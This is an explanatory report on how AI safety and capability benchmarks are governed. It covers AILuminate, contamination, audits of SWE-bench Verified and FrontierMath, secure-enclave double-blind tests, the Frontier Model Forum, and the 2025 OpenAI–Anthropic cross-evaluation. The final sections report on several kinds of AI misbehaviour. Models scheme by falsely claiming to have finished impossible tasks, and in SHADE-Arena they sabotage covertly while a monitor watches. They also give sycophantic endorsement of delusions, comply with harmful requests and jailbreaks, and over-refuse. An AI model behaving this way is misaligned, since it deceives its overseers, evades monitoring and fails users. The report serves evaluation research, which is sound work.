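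For AILuminate, the candidates are chatbots and a correct answer is one that follows the rules. A prompt that every chatbot refuses has a flat curve and may be replaced. But MLCommons's estimates will be less certain than those for a major exam, because it has tested about a hundred models, many closely related, whereas a major exam has thousands of candidates. A safety test also has some reason to keep easy prompts, because a new model might fail one that all earlier models passed.

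Whenever MLCommons adds or retires prompts, it plans to check that the set still covers all 12 hazards and a range of difficulty. It also wants human reviewers to handle answers its judges find ambiguous. It cites Messing (2026), in which disagreement between judges over individual items accounted for 44 to 61 percent of the variation in safety measurements. If AILuminate's judges have a similar problem, better judging could improve the grades at least as much as new prompts.

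MLCommons planned to build the first parts of this system during 2026.

### The BenchRisk scores

To support its claim that AILuminate will last, MLCommons cites scores from BenchRisk, a benchmark that evaluates other benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues, who built BenchRisk, examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways they could mislead users, along with 196 precautions. They rated each problem's severity from 0 to 1 and assumed at first that the problem was certain to occur. A benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce a problem's severity or likelihood.

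For example, developers who can take a test as often as they like may learn how to beat it. McGregor and colleagues gave this problem a severity of 0.8. They judged that AILuminate makes it 70 percent less likely by not offering its official test on demand. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, earns none.

They add up the points in five areas and convert the totals to a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares AILuminate with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles used in competitions.

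| | AILuminate | ARC-AGI (private) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity | 75 | 52 | 11 |
| Correctness | 77 | 76 | 36 |
| Comprehensiveness | 51 | 44 | 50 |
| Consistency | 81 | 62 | 62 |
| Intelligibility | 86 | 69 | 39 |
| Average | 74 | 61 | 40 |

AILuminate has the highest average of the 26 benchmarks and by far the highest longevity score. MLCommons reports a median longevity score of 5, but the median of the published scores is 5.5. Most of the other benchmarks score badly on longevity because academics released the questions so that other researchers could repeat the tests. This is good scientific practice, but it makes it easy for developers to train models on the questions.

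MLCommons calls BenchRisk "independent", which is misleading. Six of the 11 people who wrote the BenchRisk paper also co-wrote the AILuminate paper: Sean McGregor, Heather Frase, Alicia Parrish, Chris Knotz, Vassil Tashev and Kongtao Chen. MLCommons says that participants in its working group helped researchers at the UL Research Institutes develop a "benchmark of benchmark reliability", which seems to have been an early version of BenchRisk. AILuminate's authors also entered its BenchRisk scores, which BenchRisk's authors then confirmed. The BenchRisk paper discloses the shared authorship by marking AILuminate and two other benchmarks with an asterisk.

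The overlap does not make the scores wrong, and AILuminate's hidden prompts protect it better than public ones would. But people who worked on AILuminate are likely to have thought of the problems it was designed to prevent. The scores also involve a lot of judgement. When five of BenchRisk's authors separately assessed another benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions.

A longevity score measures the precautions taken with a benchmark, not how long it lasts. McGregor and colleagues compared seven benchmarks and found that scores had taken longest to improve on ARC-AGI's private version, but they considered seven too few to draw a conclusion. They acknowledge that models have since caught up with the original ARC challenge.

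### Who runs the test, and who agrees to take it

Ghosh and colleagues mention companies that sponsored AILuminate, but neither their paper nor MLCommons' FAQ names the sponsors or gives the amounts. The paper's authors include employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA, Intel, Qualcomm and Cohere, along with many academics and one person from the European Commission's AI Office. Peter Mattson, MLCommons' president, lists Google as his employer. No author lists OpenAI or Anthropic, though the paper's acknowledgments include an OpenAI employee who gave feedback or other help.

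For the first round, MLCommons selected the companies of greatest public interest, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and worked with each to choose one leading model and one smaller or cheaper model. It also tested OLMo, an older open model from a nonprofit, as a control. Sponsors could choose whether to have their models included, so a sponsor that expected a bad grade could stay out. MLCommons does not specify in its answers whether a developer can block publication of a grade after an official test.

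Outsiders cannot easily fill the gaps. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish results from the demo or practice tests. This prevents developers from advertising flattering practice scores, but it also applies to researchers who want to report embarrassing ones. MLPerf's looser rules allow unreviewed results as long as the publisher labels them.

MLCommons also needs developers' permission for a practical reason: a company's abuse detection would probably block an account that sent thousands of requests for help with crimes and weapons. MLCommons therefore makes agreements with developers to let its prompts through. It can run an open model on its own servers, but a company that offers its model only through its own service can effectively refuse to be tested. The hidden prompts also have to pass through that company's systems.

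MLCommons has some power over companies that take part. A developer must not train its chatbot to refuse whole topics just to improve its score, and the product it advertises must have the same weights, instructions and safeguards as the version MLCommons tested. If a developer breaks these rules, MLCommons can issue a public correction, withdraw the right to use its trademark or ban the system permanently, though these penalties matter only if customers care about the grade.

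One objection is that AI companies are helping to write a test that they will then take. MLCommons answers that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation's mission, that an open process defines the tests, and that several outside suppliers produced the prompts. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat and intends to check the results for fairness.

The answer is fairly convincing on favouritism between rivals, since two of Anthropic's models got the highest grade awarded even though none of the paper's authors listed Anthropic as an employer. The claim about incentives is weaker, because MLCommons's use of hidden prompts, a secret panel of judges and permanent bans suggests that some participants have a reason to cheat.

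The answer also doesn't address the interest that rivals can share in easier tests, as at C-Path. Relative grades suit that interest because some accessible systems will always get at least a Good, however dangerous their answers are. Unlike C-Path's tests, AILuminate doesn't need a regulator's acceptance. Its main safeguard is the use of outside suppliers to write prompts. Under the 2026 plan, volunteers from member companies will also be able to write them, although MLCommons intends to record who wrote each one.

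## Keeping test questions secret: contamination, hazardous content and the double-blind pilot

MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts secret because developers could train their chatbots on them. An AI test can lose its value once its questions and answers circulate, because models learn from text that may include them. Drug companies didn't have this problem with KIM-1, a protein measured in urine to detect kidney injury. They could publish everything about the test, and a rat's kidney would still release the protein only after an injury, so the test remained as useful after ten companies had adopted it as before.

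The Alzheimer's coalition had a mild version of this problem when it hid the scores from study 1014 to check its model. The records were still useful after the check, and the coalition could add the trial to its data. But once an AI model has trained on a benchmark question, nobody can be confident of making it unlearn the answer.

### How memorised answers raise a score

Contamination is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of the questions on a 100-question benchmark without having seen them. If its training data included 20 of the questions and it memorised the answers, it would get those 20 right, plus 60 percent of the other 80, which is 48. It would score 68 percent, 8 points above its true ability.

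If m is the share of questions memorised and p is the model's true ability, then:

Score = m + (1 − m)p

With one fifth of the questions memorised, the formula gives these results.

| True ability | Observed score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 14 points |
| 60% | 68% | 8 points |
| 90% | 92% | 2 points |

Contamination raises weaker models' scores more, so it makes models look more alike than they are. It can also reverse a ranking. An uncontaminated model with a true ability of 65 percent would appear worse than the model that scored 68.

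An evaluator who knew m could solve the formula for p to correct the score, but evaluators rarely know m. If they guessed that the model had memorised only a tenth of the questions, they would put its true ability at about 64 percent. Real contamination is also less clear-cut, because a model may half-remember an answer.

There is good evidence that contamination is common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xu, Wang and colleagues found strong signs of it in about half of the 31 models they tested in 2024. It also cites Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), who found that the effect on scores grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. Larger models seem to be better at memorising, which makes the most capable models harder to test reliably.

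### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

For some time, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of whether a model can fix software. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the unrepaired code, and writes a fix. A program then checks the fix with tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and discarding the bad ones.

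In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two OpenAI investigations into whether the models or the test explained the slow progress.

In the first, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests required details missing from the description. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so correct fixes that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features that the description had left out. The other seven had various faults.

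OpenAI audited only hard problems, so the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is lower than for the audited set. But the 82 flawed problems are still 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved only the other problems would score about 84 percent, and the leading score was already close to that.

In the second investigation, OpenAI looked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the official fix, and had it question three other models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details that only a model familiar with the problem could give. One AI judge rated how much each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI staff then reviewed the strongest cases that the company published.

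All three models had memorized at least some of the problems. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini, given only a problem's ID number, reproduced details of the description and the fix.

The two kinds of fault made each other worse. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. A model that has seen the answer can therefore pass an unfair question that other models fail.

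In its audit, OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems each model remembered or how many points this added to its score. The models may also have learned the fixes from the original software projects, without seeing the benchmark. The score is misleading either way, but because models can learn from the public source, hiding a benchmark built from public material will not prevent contamination.

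OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It later audited that benchmark too and estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI also advised people who publish benchmarks to put them behind passwords and to include canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text that developers can search for in their training data to find and remove the benchmark. It works only if developers search for it and everyone who copies the questions also copies the string.

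### FrontierMath and the developer that owned the questions

Keeping a benchmark off the internet does not help if a developer already has the questions. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch AI did not disclose this in the announcement because it needed OpenAI's permission. OpenAI gave permission before announcing o3, which set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that the sponsor was an AI company.

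Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing. For that set, OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it could not show anyone else the problems and solutions without OpenAI's written permission.

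A verbal agreement stopped OpenAI from training on the problems, as Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged in the discussion of a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He added that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests. That is fair, since a company that misjudges its own model will make bad decisions. But a company also benefits from announcing a record, and it can want an honest score for internal use and a flattering one for the public. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Besiroglu as saying that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

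None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. But a developer can gain from seeing a test even without training on it, for example by choosing tools that suit the problems or training material on the same topics. OpenAI's rivals could not do this because they had not seen the questions. The arrangement may therefore have given OpenAI an advantage, which outsiders could neither confirm nor rule out.

The 50 reserved problems offer some protection, because a model that had memorised the other 250 should do worse on them. But with only 50 problems, chance alone could easily produce a 10-point gap between the two sets of scores for a model whose true success rate is 25 percent. The comparison would expose large-scale memorisation but probably miss the 8-point gain in the example above.

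C-Path's early rule that at least two companies had to join a project made this kind of dispute less likely.

### Tests that are dangerous to publish

Evaluators keep test questions secret to prevent contamination and because some tests contain dangerous information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, an evaluator needs questions specific enough that a correct answer would actually help. The answer key may then amount to instructions, and even the questions may reveal which steps experts find difficult. Tests of hacking ability raise a similar problem if they include working attacks on software that people still use.

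Results can be sensitive too. A criminal could use a detailed table showing which model helps most with a certain kind of attack to choose one. A description of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same.

Drug companies also had secrets, but they could usually remove them and still have something worth sharing. Members of the Alzheimer's coalition, for example, shared only data from the control arms of their trials. A test of dangerous knowledge often can't measure that knowledge without its sensitive content, so an evaluator who removes that content may have little left to share.

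Evaluators therefore tend to share such tests with governments and few others. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of the most advanced systems. CAISI's agreements with American developers serve a similar purpose. This keeps the material from people who might misuse it, but the public has to accept officials' conclusions largely on trust.

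Evaluators can disclose a lot about a hazardous test without revealing its content. They could publish the number of questions, the question writers' qualifications, how often graders agreed and how well human experts scored. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends giving people enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

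### What each remedy costs

Evaluators have several ways to protect a test, and all of them make it harder for outsiders to check something.

| Remedy | How it protects the test | What outsiders cannot easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden set | The evaluator publishes scores but not questions | Whether the questions and answers are sound |
| Rotating items | The evaluator replaces questions as they wear out | Whether this year's test is as hard as last year's |
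| Trusted third party | An outside body holds the questions and runs the test | Whether it is independent of the developers |
| Access agreement without logging | The developer promises not to keep the prompts | Whether it kept the promise |
| Secure hardware | Encryption hides the prompts from the developer and the model from the evaluator | Whether the questions are sound, and whether any hidden code is safe |

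Keeping test questions hidden works well for open-weight models, which evaluators can run themselves. It works much less well when the prompts have to pass through the developer's systems, as with many of the chatbots that AILuminate grades, because the first test exposes the questions to the company with the most to gain from seeing them. Truong, Wang and colleagues also point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private benchmarks create problems of trust.

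Replacing test questions regularly limits the damage from a leak, because a leaked question soon leaves the test. But the evaluator has to keep paying for new questions, and a change in a model's score may be due to the new questions. MLCommons argues that a benchmark can keep its prompts private while opening its methods, including its rules for retiring prompts, to criticism. An evaluator could also publish retired questions that are not hazardous, so that others could check them for mistakes.

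External evaluators bring expertise and some independence, but they need developers to give them access. They face "a lopsided power dynamic" and possible conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that debates about access have focused on developers' security and neglected evaluators' privacy, without which it is hard to trust evaluators' independence.

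The simplest remedy is a contract in which the developer agrees not to log the evaluator's prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google DeepMind say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that such agreements have long kept outside prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues are less confident, because prompts could still leak into later training by accident. Both could be right, since even the developer might not notice an accidental leak.

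Developers could instead give evaluators a copy of the model, but they regard the weights as valuable trade secrets and worry about misuse. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its benchmark secret.

### How a secure enclave works

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that used hardware to keep both the model and the prompts secret. Its partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, MLCommons, OpenMined and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). OpenMined is the nonprofit that also works with CAISI on confidential testing. AVERI is a think tank that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, and its founder, Miles Brundage, wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it was planning some pilot audits but did not mainly intend to be an auditor.

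The pilot ran in a secure enclave, a protected environment inside a computer. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory and keeps the keys in the hardware, so even the computer's owner should not be able to read the data.

The two sides rely on attestation to learn what the enclave will do with their data, which encryption alone would not show them. The chip uses a secret key from the factory to sign a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the software in the enclave. Changing one line of the software changes the fingerprint. The chip's manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip.

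Trask and colleagues set out a test in seven steps, managed by OpenMined's PySyft software:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its prompts and scoring code.
2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side requests the signed fingerprint and checks that the enclave contains the software it expects.
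4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its material over an encrypted connection. It can black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reads and approves the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, a program confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, such as basic arithmetic, and none that could send data out.
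7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they have agreed on.

The sixth step lets a developer show that none of the thousands of simple operations in its model can leak a prompt, without revealing how the model combines them.

### What the pilot did

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered hazards including self-harm, hate speech, cyberattacks and weapons of mass harm. AVERI held the keys to the prompts and answers, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

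A conventional test through Google's servers would have exposed these prompts and made them less useful for future tests. If the enclave worked as intended, MLCommons can use them again.

Trask and colleagues do not report the model's scores, the number of prompts or how often the judges disagreed. Isaac and colleagues direct readers to their technical report for the project's "methodology and findings", but it shows only that the procedure ran, not how safe Gemini is.

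### Who still had to trust whom

An enclave still requires trust. Users usually assume that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer will not conspire against them. They also have to trust the manufacturer's lowest-level software, which is not public, and hope that the secrets in the chip never leak.

In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer. AVERI tried to keep its prompts from Google while using a computer in Google's data centre. Google's services also signed and verified the report that showed AVERI what software was running. AVERI could not fully rebuild that software to check it, because the process requires private signing keys.

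The approved list in step six did not cover everything either. Gemini uses some proprietary components, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts. Google told AVERI about this limit in advance, and AVERI accepted it.

Trask and colleagues disclose all these weaknesses. Isaac and colleagues do not mention them, and state that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". More accurately, Google would have had to tamper with its own system to see them. This is better than a promise not to keep logs, because a leak would probably have to be deliberate. But the evaluator must still trust Google not to tamper, even though the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" implies that no trust is needed.

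The problem is not unique to Google. Stanford researchers ran a private chatbot on an H100, the NVIDIA chip used in the pilot, which they rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that their demonstration still required trust in Microsoft because some of Azure's code was closed. Renting an enclave from a company with no stake in the result would help, if the developer was willing to put its model there.

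### How much slower it is

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 percent, a figure they took from NVIDIA, which makes the chip. They did not publish their own measurement.

Another project in 2026 measured larger slowdowns. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA chips. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave slowed ordinary use by about 7 percent. A second setup had a slowdown of 11 percent. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used, so they had no reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

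The slowdown rose to 33 percent for GLM-5.1 when researchers also recorded what was happening inside the model. The chip itself runs at nearly full speed in an enclave, but it has to encrypt its communication with the rest of the computer. Normally it receives the instructions for each token in one batch. With the recording software, it receives them one by one, so encryption delays each token hundreds of times instead of once.

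Even a third more computing time is acceptable for most tests. The demand on people's time will probably be the bigger burden, and Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. They also need to show that the method works on a much larger scale, since the Gemini test ran on a single chip and the largest models need many. Connecting several enclaves creates new risks. For example, the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model's design.

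### Was it the first?

Google DeepMind claims the first double-blind evaluation of a "proprietary, frontier class" model. The qualifier matters because others had already tried the method.

In 2024, OpenMined ran a similar test with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a session in which the participants wrote, approved and ran an evaluation in 28 minutes on a shared call. Moving the data and running the test took only 71 seconds of that. But neither side risked exposing any secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own, and five rows from a biology dataset for the institute's secret questions. Everyone could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

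MLCommons had also helped test encrypted medical-imaging models in a Google enclave. GLM-5.1, which Pour Demain used, was probably closer to the frontier than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but its weights were public, so the model did not need protecting.

The claim therefore holds if "frontier class" includes a small model from an earlier generation. OpenAI's audit had used a Gemini 3 model six months before the announcement. The new achievement was that two organisations risked material they wanted to keep secret. This was difficult because it required security staff and lawyers to agree.

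OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* exaggerates in saying that one side had to take a risk in every earlier AI evaluation, because anyone testing an open-weight model on their own computers could already keep their questions private. OpenMined names Google among its early funders, and half of the 30 people who wrote the technical report list Google as an affiliation. Four contributors from AVERI and one from Singapore's institute provide some balance, but no outside group has yet examined the system.

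### Who checks a secret test?

An enclave can show which software ran, but not whether customers will get the same model. Developers update their products often. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post proposing that outside auditors test models before each release, acknowledges that it is hard to verify that the released model is the one they tested.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. Trask and colleagues report that Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that one company had privately tested 27 versions of a model on a popular ranking site and then published the best result. This can happen even if no version has seen the questions in advance, and enclaves don't prevent it. The procedure lets the two sides decide who receives the results, so to prevent selective publication they would have to agree beforehand to publish every score.

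Keeping a test secret also doesn't make it relevant. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the particular settings tested.

The hardest issue may be the quality of the questions. Three engineers had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI still found 82 bad ones. It could do so because the problems, tests and official fixes were public. If the benchmark had been secret, a developer with a poor score could not have told whether its model or the test was at fault. A double-blind test makes this worse, because the developer does not see even its own model's answers.

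The kidney consortium's experience points to a solution. The outside pathologist who regraded the rat tissue disagreed with many of Novartis's grades. Someone outside the company had to see the slides to discover this, but nobody had to publish them.

A secret AI test could have a similar second reader, who signs a confidentiality agreement and has had no part in writing the test. AVERI would not quite fit this role for AILuminate, because its representatives belonged to the working groups that defined the hazards and the rules for judging answers. MLCommons plans to report how many of its prompts have been reviewed by qualified people, which would be useful, but MLCommons itself will decide who is qualified.

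The second reader could check a random sample of 400 prompts, which would be enough for a rough estimate of how many are faulty. OpenAI's method, which required more than 800 individual reviews for 138 problems, would be far too expensive for the full set of 12,000. If the reader found faults in 40 of the 400, the true rate would probably be between 7 and 13 percent, and the evaluator could publish that estimate without revealing any prompts.

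## The Frontier Model Forum and developers testing each other's models

Some of the people best able to find faults in a developer's secret safety tests work for its rivals. Six leading AI companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which could arrange such checks, and they have agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards. But the best-documented case of rivals checking each other is a 2025 exercise by two of the members, OpenAI and Anthropic.

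### Who runs the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), named the same six members when he testified to Congress in June. xAI, France's Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not members, although xAI has a testing agreement with CAISI.

Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees Meserole, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum has the US tax status of a trade association, though it says it does not lobby. C-Path, by comparison, gets about a third of its revenue from industry.

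In the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders also promised an advisory board whose members would have varied backgrounds and perspectives. The Forum had not yet set up the board that October, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023). The Forum's current summary of its governance mentions only the director and the members' board.

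When Meserole took the job, the Forum's founders and several philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to a fund for independent safety researchers, as reported in The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*.

### What the members agreed to share

In March 2025, 20 months after the Frontier Model Forum launched, all its members signed an agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information.

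| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data, and other ways around a model's safeguards |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, and signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously |

Sharing is voluntary, and only member companies receive the information. The Forum says the scope is narrow, covering major risks to national security and public safety. The third category is closest to evaluation science, because a company usually learns about a dangerous capability by testing for it. But a member could warn the others about a capability without showing them the test or the score.

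A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It did not say how much they had shared or which companies had contributed. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. These datasets are the nearest thing in AI to the Alzheimer's coalition's pooled records, but the Forum does not say whether members contributed existing test items or wrote new ones together.

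The members have also used the Forum to protect their businesses. A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies copying their models through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. If the report is right, rivals will share sensitive information when they face a common commercial threat, though detecting copying is a different task from measuring safety.

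Governments are not party to the agreement. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) suggests that a developer might voluntarily tell an agency about a new capability or early test findings. Its slides on the NIST website, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response*, distinguish such voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company informs an authority within a set period after something has gone wrong.

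### Guidance for everyone, data for members

Most of what the Forum has published on testing is general guidance. The table separates the published material from material the Forum has described but not released.

| Work | Type | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Update on red-teaming, October 2023 | Guidance | Anyone |
| Brief on thresholds for safety frameworks, February 2025 | Guidance | Anyone |
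| Brief on reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations, March 2025 | Guidance | Anyone |
| Jailbreak Rating Framework, 2026 draft | Scoring method | Anyone |
| Collections of jailbreaks | Shared data | Members |
| Evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts | Shared data | Not public |

The Forum does not appear to have published any members' test results in pooled form.

The rating framework is the most specific of the public documents. Companies already grade jailbreaks, each in its own way, and the Forum wants a common scale for those that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that raters give a jailbreak between zero and three points on each of four questions:

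- How much does it let an attacker do that other tools do not?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How easy is it to use?
- How easy is it to discover?

The first question matters most and limits the effect of the others. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic might score zero, because criminals can already buy that service. A jailbreak scores three if it gives the attacker everything an unprotected model could.

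A jailbreak's score can fall as technology improves. If a jailbreak gets three points for capability gain this year, and next year a free model can do the same thing without a jailbreak, the score will fall even though an attacker could do as much damage as before. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding which flaws to fix first, but not for tracking the total danger from AI. The Forum was taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advised against relying on it before then.

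### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They exchanged results to catch misunderstandings, then published separate reports on 27 August. Anthropic's report is *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI's has almost the same title (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic thanks OpenAI staff and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a testing organisation, for facilitating the exercise, but does not mention the Forum in its acknowledgments.

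| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Access | Public API, with some safety filters relaxed | Public API, with some safety filters relaxed |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, hallucination, scheming |

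OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed filters outside the models because the filters would have blocked some of the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and users of ChatGPT or the Claude app might have encountered extra safeguards. Neither company gave the other an unreleased model.

### Anthropic's simulated users

In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 that rarely refuses requests simulated a user and the setting in conversations with the AI model being tested. It worked from 250 starting instructions and held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model then scored the tested model's behaviour, usually without being told which model it was judging.

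GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with harmful requests, such as making drugs or planning terrorist attacks, after instructions that encouraged cooperation, and they often complied when the simulated user simply asked. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, while Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, sometimes endorsing a user's apparent delusions. However, o3 refused too much, scoring high for inappropriate refusal in about 4 percent of conversations, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4.

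Bowman and colleagues also tested the models with a second automated auditor, which chose its own lines of attack and ran 50 investigations of each model. This time, they found that o3 was no more resistant to misuse than the Claude models. The ranking therefore depended partly on which of Anthropic's tools they used.

In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model has to do an ordinary task while secretly completing a harmful one, and a second model watches for sabotage. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Most of the gap seems to have come from Anthropic's software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a particular disadvantage. The gap therefore may not mean that the Claude models are more dangerous.

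### OpenAI's jailbreaks, trivia and impossible tasks

OpenAI first tested whether the models would follow a system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a chatbot, when a user tried to override it. The two Claude models and o3 kept a password secret every time.

To test for hallucination, OpenAI asked the models factual questions without letting them search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, so they made few errors but also gave few correct answers. On one set of questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

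This makes it hard to say which model is better. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Another model, given the same questions, refuses 70 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong. The second model gives users fewer wrong answers, but it is no more accurate when it answers, and it is much less useful.

To test for scheming, Apollo Research helped OpenAI build 13 simulated workplaces in which a model had a reason to deceive someone. In one, the model had an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and found almost no difference between its own models and Anthropic's. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports average scheming rates below 25 percent for every model. These averages don't show whether a model's scheming was concentrated in a few scenarios.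 A model that always schemed in one scenario and never in the other 12 would average about 8 percent, the same as a model that schemed in about 8 percent of the runs of every scenario.

### The tests had faults too

Neither company identified a serious danger in its own models that its staff had completely missed. OpenAI had already found that its reasoning models tended to be safer, and the weaknesses Anthropic reported mostly matched problems OpenAI was working on. OpenAI valued the tests on subjects it had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing and the spiritual language some models adopt in long conversations. Anthropic said OpenAI's work had given it new evidence about how its models follow instructions and resist attack.

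The exchange revealed more about the tests than about the models. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and an automated grader judged the answers. The Claude models appeared slightly less resistant than o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap.

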